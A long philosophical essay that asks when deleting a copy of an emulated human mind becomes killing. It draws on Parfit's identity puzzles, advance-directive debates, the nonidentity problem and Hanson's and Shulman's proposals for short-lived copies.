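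In Parfit's *Psychological Spectrum*, a surgeon alters a patient's mind by flipping many switches. Each one removes a few memories, adds a few of Napoleon's, or changes the patient's character slightly. The patient clearly survives the first few switches, which leave him missing some memories and more bad-tempered. After all of them, he has no psychological connection to the man he was, yet no single switch seems to make the difference between life and death.

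His *Physical Spectrum* varies the body. Surgeons replace 1, 50 or 99 per cent of the patient's cells with exact duplicates, and at the far end they destroy him and build a Replica. Nobody could find a critical percentage by experiment, because the person who woke up would be inclined to think he was the patient whatever share had been replaced, and this would not show that he was. Trying to find a critical second by questioning Mara's copy would run into the same problem. Ten seconds after the split she thinks she is Mara, and she may well still think so after ten years.

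In Parfit's *Combined Spectrum*, a range of imagined cases, surgeons change progressively more of a patient's body and mind. In the last case, they destroy the patient and make a Replica of Greta Garbo as she was at 30. The Replica is clearly not the patient, so he cannot survive in every case. Either a sharp line somewhere in the range separates the cases he survives from those he doesn't, or in the middle cases there is no answer to whether the resulting person is him. Parfit calls such a question *empty*, because someone who knew how many cells the surgeons had replaced and which memories remained would have nothing further to find out.

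Parfit compares this with a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules and some of the old members. If the club's rules don't cover the gap, "Is it the same club?" may have no answer, even when all the facts are known. But two clubs that exist at the same time are different clubs, even if they are exactly alike. He says the same may be true of a man and his Replica when their lives overlap, because it makes a real difference which of them will feel a pain.

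This limits what the spectrum cases can show about Mara. After the split, the question of whether the copy and the original are two minds has a definite answer, since either could have a headache while the other felt well. But the question of whether deleting the copy ends a person's life or only a part of it may be empty. After six months, someone might know everything the copy had done and could still do, and everything the original shared with her, and still not know what to call the deletion.

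Williams found this kind of answer incredible. If someone will be in agony tomorrow, it seems that he either will or won't be me, and can't be partly me. The copy could similarly object that deletion will end her experience completely, whether she has run for ten seconds or ten years. This is a reason to reject Start, but it doesn't help anyone who accepts Start to find a later point at which deletion becomes killing.

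David Lewis suggested another way to handle the spectrum. As Gustafsson explains, Lewis could allow that being a person comes in degrees, so that two stages of a life can belong to the same person to some degree. In a middle case, the answer could then be "partly". For Mara, this would replace one dividing line with a scale, but somebody would still have to say how much harm goes with each point on it.

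### Living without a natural line

The partial-replacement figures used earlier give one such scale, on which each second of delay during the first day adds roughly 15 seconds to the copy's loss. Later seconds add less, but over ten years the additions total about 39 years. On this view, Step seems true because 15 seconds is far too little to turn a harmless act into a killing. But Step wrongly treats deletion as either harmless or a killing, which hides the small loss that every second adds.

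The word "killing" can hide differences in how much a deletion destroys. Parfit (1973) noted that all our relatives are equally our relatives, even though some are much closer than others, as a sister is compared with a third cousin. Similarly, a language might have one word for every deletion past some point, even though some of those deletions destroyed far more than others. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel describes a similar mismatch between gradual changes in a restored person and the crude categories "same person" and "different person".

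A scale also lets small losses add up across copies. If a one-day copy loses about 15 days of life when she is deleted, deleting a thousand such copies causes as much loss as one death that takes away forty years. Someone who believes that killing wrongs a person in a way no number of small losses can equal will reject this sum, and will have to say when that wrong begins. Someone who thinks the original makes up for very little of the copy's future has less use for the scale, because the loss is already large one second after the split.

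Someone could insist that there is a sharp line but nobody can know where it is. Parfit finds it hard to believe that life or death could depend on a trivial difference, or that there could be such a line without any possible evidence of its location. He thinks the view is defensible only if a person is something separate from the brain, the body and experiences, such as a soul. If a soul carried memory and character, there would be a point at which a patient changed completely as surgeons replaced more and more of the brain. The evidence that the mind depends on the brain, and that connectedness can fall to any degree, counts against the existence of such a soul.

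An employer who nevertheless believed that deletion becomes killing at some unknown point would have to treat each deletion as a risk. If he thought that point was equally likely to fall anywhere in the first ten years, he would put the chance of killing someone at about 1 in 3,650 for a copy deleted after one day and 1 in 10 for a copy deleted after one year. He would have much the same reason to become more cautious over time as an employer who thought the loss itself was growing.

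Most people don't suppose there is a hidden fact about whether eight or sixteen grains of sand make a heap, even if they are unsure what to call them. If killing is like this, deleting Mara's copy after a minute is clearly not killing, deleting her after ten years clearly is, and for some months or years in between there is no correct answer. Step is then not true of every second, although nobody can name a second at which it is false. This view matches how people use many ordinary words, but it doesn't give the employer much guidance in the middle of the range. That middle range has no sharp edges either, since no particular second is the last clear case of harmless deletion.

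People can decide that ten grains make a heap and nine do not. Parfit accepts that they could settle questions of identity in the same way, but he thinks such a decision cannot have any rational or moral importance in itself. It would be irrational to treat one case as being as good as ordinary survival and the next as being as bad as death merely because somebody had drawn a line between them. For everyday purposes, he suggests that people could speak of "earlier selves" within one life, with each speaker choosing where one self ends, depending on the context. Mara's sister could speak like this about the copy, but a criminal court could not let each witness choose where one self ends.

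### The 14-day rule

Lawmakers have drawn a line across a gradual process in embryo research. Parfit (1973) used the question "When precisely does an embryo become a person?" to discuss whether being a person is all or nothing. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended letting scientists study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, a limit that did not depend on answering that question. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and several other countries adopted similar rules.

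Fourteen days was chosen partly because the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form, appears at about that time. Before then an embryo can still divide into identical twins, so some people doubt that it is one individual yet. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. None of these changes happens at an exact moment on the fourteenth day. But a count of days was a rule that scientists could follow and inspectors could check, and the public could see that research had a limit.

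For decades the 14-day rule barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Two teams came close in 2016. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit, which only Parliament could introduce. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* describes part of the council's review of the rule, in which members of the UK public tried interactive displays and considered different ways of governing embryo research.

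A limit for copies could have the same practical advantages. It could be based on a natural event, such as the first night's sleep, and rounded to a number an inspector could check, such as 16 hours. But the biological reasons for the 14-day rule do not apply to copies. A 13-day embryo has never had an experience, whereas Mara's copy can think, feel pain and make plans from her first second. An embryo loses the ability to become twins, but the employer can copy an emulation again on any day of its life. Supporters of a limit would have to show that deletion does little harm before the line, which people who reject Start deny.

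### Loss and law

Whether the law should set a threshold is a separate question from whether a copy's loss has one. Most legal thresholds are set at some point in a gradual change. People's judgment matures gradually, for example, but a fixed voting age is simple to apply and treats people of the same age alike. Parfit's objection to conventional lines does not count against a legal threshold of this kind, because a legislator can forbid deletion after 16 hours without believing that a copy deleted just after that point loses much more than one deleted just before it.

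The best legal line could also be far from any point where the loss changes sharply. If employers often lied about how long their copies had run, a legislator might forbid all deletions without consent, including some that did very little harm. If the loss grew steadily, the law could make penalties rise with divergence time instead of drawing a single line. Schwitzgebel similarly asks in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* whether killing a restored person is murder, and whether it matters if her backup is ten days or ten years old. He also imagines a villain who secretly deletes someone's backup. The victim may never need the backup or notice it is gone, but Schwitzgebel is sure that the villain has wronged her by putting her at risk. He is less sure whether the wrong resembles assault or reckless endangerment.

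A legal limit would have to specify whether it counts clock time or the time the copy experiences. At a thousand times human speed, a copy lives for almost two years in 16 hours of clock time, so a limit in clock time would permit deleting people who had learned new trades and made new friends. A limit in experienced time would avoid this, and the computer could log how much time a copy had experienced. It would be much easier for a court to establish this than to establish when she had first changed her mind about something important or lost half of her links to Mara.

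## Whether consent given before the split still binds the copy

Suppose Mara signs an agreement at 8:50 that lets her employer copy her at 9:00 and delete the copy when a job is done. In return, he will pay the original a bonus. After the split, both women remember signing, but the original gets the bonus and the copy faces deletion.

If the employer deletes the copy after ten seconds, the agreement Mara signed seems to cover the copy about as well as consent covers anyone. The copy remembers signing, still has the same reasons, and would probably sign again. A patient who signs a form before an operation is unconscious when the surgeon begins, but her consent still counts. After a year, though, the copy may have a trade and friends that Mara knew nothing about when she signed.

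The year could weaken the agreement in two ways. The agreement may lose its authority, if the copy has changed so much that Mara had no right to decide for her. It may also become poor evidence of what the copy now wants. Authority and good evidence often exist without each other. A husband may know exactly what his wife would order in a restaurant, but that doesn't give him the right to order for her. A will has authority over who inherits, even if the dead woman would have changed it had she lived another week.

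The agreement also has a weakness from the start. When Mara signed, she could look forward to two mornings, one with a bonus and one with a deletion. A second after nine, the copy learns that she is the copy and that someone else will collect the money. She may change her mind at once, even though her character hasn't changed. If Mara pictured herself only as the woman with the bonus when she signed, she was treating the copy as somebody else, and nobody can consent to another adult's death. Her consent counts for more if she also pictured waking up as the copy and was willing to be deleted.

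### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Doctors already deal with *advance directives*, documents in which people of sound mind set out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that a directive can have authority even over a patient who now wants the opposite.

Dworkin argued that we should respect people's choices because autonomy lets them shape their lives around their own values. He preferred this "integrity view" to the "evidentiary view", on which we respect people's choices because they generally know their own interests best. The evidentiary view gives an old directive little weight, since people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances they have never met. It also fails to explain why others must respect choices that the chooser knows are bad for her, such as refusing treatment so that somebody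 else can have it. On the integrity view, someone who cares about the shape of her whole life will care how it ends, so her right to autonomy covers the years when she can't exercise it. Dworkin called this *precedent autonomy*.

Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document telling doctors to refuse him one even if he begs for it. If he later begs with a clear head, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day. But suppose the accident that makes the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he begs for it but would be appalled once he recovered his senses. Giving him the blood would then violate his autonomy. Dworkin concludes that a later plea cancels an earlier decision only if the person making it still has the capacity to run his own life.

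Patients with serious dementia have lost that capacity, so Dworkin argues that their earlier directives still stand. He admitted that this has "austere consequences", since respecting a patient's autonomy would require doctors to let her die even if she pleads to live, because of a document she signed years earlier. Doctors might be unable to bring themselves to do this, or might have other good reasons to refuse, but refusing would still go against her autonomy.

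In a later book, Dworkin discussed Margo, an Alzheimer's patient who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. A medical student who met her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented. Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argued for limits on such directives because deciding in advance has shortcomings and because there are moral and legal duties to protect people living with disabilities. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, questioned Dworkin's premise that demented patients have lost the capacity for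 autonomy.

Mara's copy does not need either of these replies. Unlike many dementia patients, she can read the agreement, explain what deletion means and say no. She is like the Witness who begs while thinking clearly. So even under Dworkin's theory, which gives earlier decisions unusual power, her refusal cancels the agreement, whether she split from Mara ten minutes ago or ten years ago.

The agreement matters more when the copy can't answer. If she is asleep or paused and has never changed her mind, the employer can fairly say that she still agrees. Ten seconds after the split, there has been no time to ask her. But Dworkin also required an actual decision that took the patient's present circumstances into account, and he thought a guess based on her habits was not enough. If Mara agreed that a copy could be deleted after an afternoon's work, she did not agree to the deletion of one the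 employer has kept on for two years.

### How much connection an agreement needs

If a patient with dementia is a different person from the one who signed her advance directive, the directive lets one person dispose of another's life. Dresser was the first to raise this objection to directives, according to *Descendants and Advance Directives*. Allen Buchanan called it "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem". Dworkin assumed that the patient is the same person who signed, and he accepted that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not.

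Buchanan's *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* compares views of how much psychological continuity a person needs to remain the same person. If she needs a great deal, her directive might lapse after a moderate illness, and if she needs very little, it might survive a severe one. As a compromise, Buchanan proposed that permanent unconsciousness and neurological dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person at all. In those cases no new person has replaced the old one, so doctors don't have to choose between two people. This doesn't help Mara's employer, because the copy is plainly a person.

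Dowie (2024) notes in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* that, on Parfit's view of identity, a patient's earlier refusal of life-saving treatment would not be self-determining at all if she has lost psychological continuity. Even after ten years, Mara's copy keeps her continuity with the woman who signed the agreement. Only connectedness has faded, and Parfit finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as connectedness does. But he also thinks that a person's ties to herself tomorrow are not much closer than her ties to herself next month, and perhaps not very much closer than those to herself next year. By his standard, a year should weaken the agreement only a little.

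If Mara borrowed money from a friend the week before the split, no one would think the original owed less a year later because she had changed. Yet she has changed about as much since the split as the copy has. If change alone freed the copy from the agreement, it would also free the original from the debt.

The copy's better argument is that Mara signed away a life. People must often pay what they owe even when they regret the bargain, but a man who has promised someone a kidney may still refuse on the morning of the operation. Nobody may take it from him, though he might have to return any money he took.

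### The Nineteenth-Century Russian

Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

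Most people believe that someone who has received a promise can always release the other person from it, as long as his judgement is sound. This holds even if the promise was worded to rule out release, just as a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order can still call off the attack. So if the husband's mind is sound, the wife can think herself bound only if she made her promise, in some sense, to somebody else. Parfit thinks she might reasonably see it this way, because she loves the young man she married and he is no longer there to release her. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complex than Parfit supposed and that living in his world might be far harder than he allows.

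Mara could make a similar arrangement by giving her sister the power to delete the copy and making her promise to use it after a year, whatever the copy says. When the year is up, the copy asks the sister to break the promise and the original asks her to keep it. Both remember receiving the promise, and both have changed since then. If the copy has changed too much to release the sister from the promise, then the original has changed too much to speak for Mara as she was before the split, and the sister would still have a duty to that earlier Mara, whom neither can represent.

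The Russian's older self would lose an inheritance but not his life. Loyalty to the young man could be a good enough reason to let the peasants have the land, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to kill somebody who objects. In discussing imprudence, Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking and cares little about the man who will suffer for it fifty years later. He compares such future selves to future generations, who have no vote and need protection, and concludes that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Calling the copy a later self, or someone new, therefore makes Mara's signature harder to justify, because she has less right to sign for it.

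Shulman suggests that emulations might agree to timed deletion to keep their values from drifting, which is close to the Russian's motive. Under such an agreement, an employer could treat any refusal as proof that the copy's values had drifted, and then no refusal would ever count.

### How long the agreement remains good evidence

How well the signature predicts the copy's wishes depends on how willing Mara was when she signed. Suppose that willingness varies between people, that those above the average sign, and that willingness drifts as slowly as character, at the correlation of 0.96 a year estimated earlier. If Mara starts one standard deviation above the average, the chance that the copy would refuse is well under one in a thousand after one year and about one in five after ten. If she only just agreed, at a fifth of a standard deviation above the average, the chance is about a quarter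 after one year and about 43 per cent after ten.

This calculation leaves out most of what would change the copy's mind, because it assumes that she has no more to lose than before. She may now have close friends, a child or a half-finished book. Even if her temperament and values are the same, she could refuse deletion because she has a life she wants to keep. Her signed consent is most useful as evidence of what she wants ten seconds after the split, when the employer has nothing better to go on. After a year, he would learn more by talking to her for a minute.

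Even a sincere agreement can be poor evidence of what Mara would have chosen if left alone. Shulman thinks that people could use psychological techniques to make emulations more willing to sacrifice themselves, and that an emulation who cares only about her own future selves would have a reason to use these techniques. If she expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will do best if each cares about the other as much as about herself. After such training, a copy might accept deletion gladly, but her employer would still have to ask whether she had been free to want anything else.

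### Agreements made before the copy exists

In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the gains that Shulman expects from self-sacrificing emulations. He wrote that emulations have an added advantage because copies can agree to the "terms" of their lives before they are created. An emulation would agree to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay to live. Hanson expected some selection for emulations who accept such deals peacefully, though much less than loyal devotion to a group would require.

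Whether a copy can consent before the split depends on how many people existed then. On David Lewis's view, two people shared Mara's childhood, so the copy was already there and signed along with the original. But if the split creates a new person, Mara signed for someone else. Hanson's terms are more lenient than Mara's in one respect, because a copy who earned enough could go on living.

An employer might answer that it doesn't matter who signed, because the copy would not exist without the agreement and a short good life is better than none. Philosophers discuss the same argument about children as the *nonidentity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes an example by Gregory Kavka in which a couple take $50,000 from a wealthy man and sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. Without the contract,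 they would have conceived a different child at another time, or none at all. In the version told by Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, the master is fairly enlightened, and the child would insist that his life was worth living. The couple's act seems outrageous, but it is hard to say how it made things worse for the child.

David Boonin accepts that the couple did nothing wrong if the child's life is worth living. Others, including James Woodward and David Velleman, hold that an act can violate a child's rights without making the child worse off. Woodward cites an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The agent wrongs him even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. Velleman adds that a child does not give up his birthright by being glad he was born. Parfit doubted that an act could violate the rights of someone who did not regret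 it. A copy who is pleading for her life does not regret that her employer made her, but she does object to his plan to delete her.

She objects to the deletion, but the employer's argument defends only the copying. Suppose the master could free the slave child at age ten. The child would still have been born, so the master can't defend keeping him enslaved by saying that he would otherwise never have existed. Similarly, the copy may exist only because the agreement was signed at ten to nine, but if the employer tore it up at noon instead of deleting her, she would still have lived since nine.

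The argument is weaker for copies than for children, even at the moment of creation. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, but an employer who drops the deletion clause a minute before the copy is due to start can still start the same file at the same time. The resulting copy would be the same in nearly every way and much better off. To say that she has no complaint, the employer needs a stronger claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in some of David Heyd's writing. This claim is that parents who could have chosen not to have a child cannot harm it by giving it a poor start, even if they could have given the same child a better one. Few people would accept this excuse from parents who had chosen the poor start to save money.

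The employer has one advantage over the slave's master, because the copy remembers agreeing and the child never agreed to anything. But he is then relying on the copy's consent again, and she can withdraw it.

### Refusing after ten minutes and after two years

Suppose the agreement sets no date, and the employer decides to delete the copy ten minutes after the split. She refuses. He could point out that she has hardly changed since she signed, and that the only difference is that she now has to do what she agreed to. He might suspect that Mara planned this from the start, so that the original would collect the bonus and the copy would survive. If the copy claimed that only an earlier self had signed, she would sound like the man in Parfit's example who says that his past self robbed the bank that morning.

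She might also be terrified. Parfit lists extreme stress and extraordinary temptation among the things that cloud judgement, and he thinks that someone in that state cannot simply release others from a promise. Dworkin disagrees about temptation, because he thinks at least some people who abandon their settled convictions at such moments are still exercising their autonomy. The employer can act sensibly without settling this. If he waits a day and she calms down and agrees, he has lost a day's computing, but he can't undo deleting her if she would have gone on refusing.

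After two years, on the invented rate used earlier, the copy has about 48 per cent of her direct links to the Mara who signed. Her character has changed much less, with a correlation of about 0.92 between then and now. She is likely to refuse deletion because of the life she has built since, which Mara could not have taken into account. Her refusal is now harder to explain as a scheme to cheat the employer, or as panic if she has been saying the same thing for months. Deleting her would also hurt people who had no part in the agreement.

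A refusal two years after the split is better evidence of what the copy wants than one after ten minutes, and by then Mara's signature is weaker evidence about the life the employer would be ending. That does not entitle him to ignore the early refusal, since both come from a competent adult who does not want to die. The timing matters more to what she owes him. After ten minutes he could reasonably demand the bonus back, because he has had almost nothing for it. After two years of work he has had much of what he paid for, and if he relied on her agreement to promise the job to someone else, he has a claim for that loss against whoever kept the money.

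### What a right to revoke would change

If the copy had a right to revoke, the agreement would permit deletion only until she used it. Mara could not usefully sign away that right in advance, since a promise to ignore her later wishes is like the general's order to ignore his later orders. To use the right, the copy would need to know when her employer planned to delete her and have time to answer. A copy who runs for ten seconds would have to be run for longer just so she could be asked.

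The productivity gains Shulman describes depend on deleting emulations "without objections" from them, so even rare refusals would be expensive. If 1 per cent of the 30,000 plumbers that the employer in Hanson's example ends each month refused, he would have 300 more people to deal with each month, all with the same training and all wanting to see the same daughter married. Employers would respond by copying people who seldom refuse, and they might demand a deposit from everyone else. They would also have less reason to let a job last for years, because a copy that has run longer has more to lose and is more likely to refuse.

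Even if a copy could revoke her consent to deletion, someone would still have to pay for the hardware she runs on. Under Hanson's terms, a copy who refused deletion but couldn't earn enough to keep running would be deleted a little later anyway. A right to revoke would protect her from her employer's decision to delete her, but she might be unable to use it without an income, savings or a claim on somebody else's computers.

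## Limits on how long a copy may run

Mara's employer could avoid an argument with a copy who has lived for two years by letting no copy live that long. A *lifetime cap* is a rule or design choice that fixes in advance how long a copy may run before being deleted, stored or retired. With a one-day cap, the copy he makes on Monday morning never learns a trade or brings up a child, and a fresh copy replaces her on Tuesday. But he now deletes 365 copies a year instead of one. Whether that does more or less harm depends on how the loss from deleting a copy grows with the time she has run.

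### Spurs and timed deletion

The first descriptions of short-lived copies were mostly about cost and loyalty. Hanson estimates that spurs, which last no longer than a working day, cut the cost of labour by a factor of two or three. Much of the saving probably comes from not having to run workers while they rest. He expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each day they experience, so a worker who continues from one day to the next needs 24 hours of running for 12 hours of work. A spur who starts rested and ends when the work does needs only 12, which by itself halves the cost. Leaving out weekends and holidays would reduce it further.

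An employer who ends a copy after a short run gives up what the copy learned. In Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson points out that doing a task and learning from it have always come together, so people console themselves after a dull errand by thinking that it taught them something. With emulations, employers could separate the two and pay for learning only where it was worth the price. In one version of the plumber's story, he makes a hundred copies for the day's jobs, and only the one that had the most constructive day continues. Nobody knows that morning which copy it will be, and what the other 99 learned is lost.

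Spurs are also useful for keeping secrets. A counsellor or auditor who is deleted the same evening cannot repeat what she heard, so Hanson expects emulations to use spurs in counselling, auditing and police work.

Shulman describes copies that run for less than an hour so that they stay at their peak, or for some other limited time so that their values cannot drift. He imagines a state that fills its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one saved mind, and regularly replaces each copy with a new one made from the same file. He thinks this could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny.

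If values change as slowly as character, a single day would alter them too little to detect, so a one-day cap seems excessive. It makes more sense for very large groups. If one copy in a million changed sides each day, a force of a billion would produce a thousand defectors daily. That would add up to about 365,000 after a year without a cap, while daily replacement would keep the number from rising much above a thousand.

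In his Overcoming Bias post on Shulman's paper, Hanson objects that an emulation who allows only brief copies of herself may innovate far less. Copies who adapt to different tasks become good at different things, and there may be no easy way to combine their skills in one mind. An employer who wants a single template then has to choose the copy who is best on average, and she may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If Mara's employer always restarts from Mara as she was on Monday morning, the copies who weld and the copies who keep the books all remain beginners.

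Notes from one copy to the next could pass on facts but not skills, and reading them takes time. If each one-day copy spends the first of her 12 hours reading the notes, the employer needs about 398 copies to get 365 full 12-hour days of work.

All these schemes are forecasts or design ideas, and nobody has tried them. Hanson told Fitch that he was describing what was likely, not recommending it. Shulman was working out which kinds of emulation would win in a competitive market.

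In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds very often and replace them with more productive ones. The erased minds would be psychologically mature but chronologically young, able to live for a long time but likely to end soon. Shulman and Bostrom think this could give them an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life, or to some other compensation, but they do not say how much longer that life should be.

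In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. They also list "frequent killing and replacement" among the features of current AI training that would be extremely unethical if done to humans. But they set no minimum or maximum running time for a digital mind, and they consider it too early to call for government regulation.

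### How a cap changes the total loss

An employer who needs a year of work could run one copy for a year and then delete her, or run 365 copies for a day each and delete them all. To compare these, let the loss from deleting a copy who has run for time t be proportional to t^p. If p is 2, doubling a copy's time makes her deletion four times as bad, and if p is 0, the loss is the same however long she has run.

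One copy run for a time T then loses kT^p, where k is a constant. If n copies run for T/n each, their total loss is

n × k(T/n)^p = n^(1 − p) × kT^p

So dividing the work among n copies multiplies the total loss by n^(1 − p).

| How the loss from one deletion grows | p | Total loss for 365 one-day copies, compared with one year-long copy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than time | 2 | 1/365 as much |
| In step with time | 1 | the same |
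| More slowly than time | 1/2 | about 19 times as much |
| Not at all | 0 | 365 times as much |

People who compare deletion with a forgotten party should choose p = 1. The employer destroys a total of 365 days of unshared life whether one copy lived them or many did.

Setting p = 2 suits someone who cares most about things that become more valuable the longer they continue. A day with a friend of eleven months may be worth more than a day with a stranger, and the last weeks of an apprenticeship more than the first. With p = 2, three-quarters of the year-long copy's loss comes from the second half of her year. A one-day cap prevents nearly all of the loss because no copy runs that long, but it also prevents the friendship and the apprenticeship.

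The square root, p = 1/2, fits the view that deleting a copy is bad in proportion to how far its character has drifted from the original's, so each early day adds more to the loss than a later one.

If each copy loses forty years of future life no matter when the employer deletes her, 365 deletions are 365 times as bad as one. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar result by considering the view that death is bad in itself, apart from the life it prevents. If that view is right, replacing minds quickly produces more of this badness for each year of life lived.

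The partial-replacement figures used earlier do not follow any single power of t. On those figures, a one-day copy loses about 15 days, so 365 of them lose 14.6 years in total, while one year-long copy loses about 12. Dividing the year into one-day copies increases the total loss by about a fifth. Over ten years, 3,650 one-day copies lose about 146 years, while one long-lived copy loses about 39. The long-lived copy's loss levels off because she had only forty years to lose, whereas each new one-day copy has another forty.

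This result is very sensitive to how much of the copy's future the original makes up for immediately after the split. If it makes up for only 80 per cent, each one-day copy loses about eight years. Together, the 365 copies lose about 2,930 years, compared with about 18 for the copy who runs all year. The cap, which seemed almost neutral before, is then about 165 times worse than no cap.

The loss might also come in jumps. Hanson says it is unclear whether an emulation's identity degrades gradually or in discrete steps as copies diverge. Suppose deleting a copy caused no loss before its thirtieth day and the full loss from then on. A cap of 29 days would prevent the loss, but a cap of 31 days would cause about twelve full losses a year instead of one, so a cap set slightly too long would do more harm than no cap.

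A cap can be judged by the total loss or by the largest loss to any one person. When p is 1/2, the total is 19 times larger with one-day copies, but each of them loses only a nineteenth of what the year-long copy would. Someone who thinks the largest individual loss is the worst thing about deletion could therefore support the cap, while someone who adds the losses together would instead want a minimum running time or a limit on how many copies an employer may make.

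The comparison also assumes that the employer deletes the year-long copy at the end of her year. If he would have let her keep running, she loses nothing, and no value of p makes 365 deletions better than none.

### Counting the time

A limit on how long a copy may run must specify how that time is measured. Shulman and Bostrom hold that experienced time is the right measure of what a digital mind gains from a longer life. But the time the copy experiences is not always enough to set the limit.

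If the employer pauses the copy at noon on Monday and restarts her a year later, she wakes having run for only three hours. But the original has lived another year, so she is a noticeably worse replacement for the copy than she was before the pause, even though the copy did nothing during it. A cap meant to keep the two women alike therefore has to count the original's time as well as the copy's. The employer can ignore the pause if the cap is meant only to limit how much unshared life the copy builds up.

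The employer could avoid some of this trouble by measuring how far the copy had diverged instead of counting her hours. Such a test could also account for sudden changes, such as a religious conversion. But personality questionnaires are noisy, and comparing the two files directly would reveal thousands of tiny differences without showing which mattered. In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson warns that detecting differences in values between large minds could be expensive.

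The copy would also have a stake in the result. She would have reason to exaggerate her divergence if enough of it earned her protection, perhaps by claiming that she had come to hate her old friends, and to hide it if it led to deletion, as it would in Shulman's loyal groups. Shulman expects examiners to use staged situations and to inspect the emulation software directly, which might catch some of this deception.

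Bostrom and Shulman's safeguards against harmful changes to a mind include letting an earlier saved state see the effects of a change and approve or veto it. A Mara saved at nine o'clock could examine the copy in the same way and say whether she still recognised herself. This would be a strange duty, because her answer might decide whether someone else lived. She would also be a new copy, so somebody would have to decide how long she may run.

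A fixed time limit is cruder than a test the copy could fail at any moment, but it gives her some warning. If she knows from the start that she will run until six o'clock, she can write down what the original should know and avoid making promises for the next day.

### Asking for more time

The employer could keep a fixed limit but let the copy ask for an extension, which would work much like a right to revoke her consent. This could be very expensive. If, as Hanson thinks, running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed, and forty years cost 14,600 times as much as one day. If only one copy in a hundred asked for forty years and got them, the average cost per one-day copy would rise by the cost of 146 days of experience, far more than the employer saves by using spurs.

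This calculation assumes that the copy is supported without working from her second day on, though in practice she could work. Hanson expects most wages to settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation, so a copy who found another job might cover her own running costs, and the employer would need to pay only for the time between jobs. A copy trained for a single task that is no longer needed would have more difficulty supporting herself.

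The money for an extension would be safer if somebody set it aside before the split. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They suggest that societies might then require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A similar bond for each copy would ensure that there was money to keep running her when she asked for an extension. The size of the bond would largely determine how many copies people made. Requiring enough for forty years of running would put an end to one-day copies, but a week's worth would barely help a copy who could not find work in that time.

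The default also matters. If copies are deleted unless they ask for an extension, the extension helps only those who know about it and dare to ask. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard where an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. An employer who chose only workers who never asked for anything could offer generous extensions and never have to grant one. If each copy continued unless she chose to end, he would at least need her answer, though he might have picked her because he knew what she would say.

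### Storage and slow retirement

A copy that reaches its time limit can be stored instead of deleted. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced AI systems preserve enough information to reconstruct those systems later, and preferably the full state of each instance when it is terminated. They suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running a system on storing it.

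Storing Mara's copy instead of deleting her would pause her life for an unknown length of time. How much this helps depends on the chance that somebody restarts her. If that chance is one in ten, her expected loss is still nine-tenths of what it would be under deletion. Her friends lose her company in the meantime, and a child she was bringing up could be an adult before she wakes.

Short-lived copies also need more storage for each hour they run. A copy's file is about as large after an hour as after a year, so a thousand one-hour copies leave a thousand files, while one copy who runs for a thousand hours leaves one. An employer could reduce this by saving only what had changed since the split. One commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, an online discussion of a talk, notes that the Unix operating system already does something similar. A newly copied program shares its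 parent's memory and gets new memory only for the parts that change. The commenter says that ending a copy on such a system would mean losing only some new memories. This describes what the computer would erase, but leaves open whether the copy would also lose a future.

Where full storage costs too much, Bostrom and Shulman would keep enough information to work out the final state exactly. For Mara's copy, that would mean the nine o'clock file, any random numbers the program used, and a record of everything she saw and heard on Monday. To get her back, a technician would have to run all of Monday again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a second run adds a second stream of experience. If they are right and the copy spent Monday in pain, recovering her would mean putting a mind through the same pain again.

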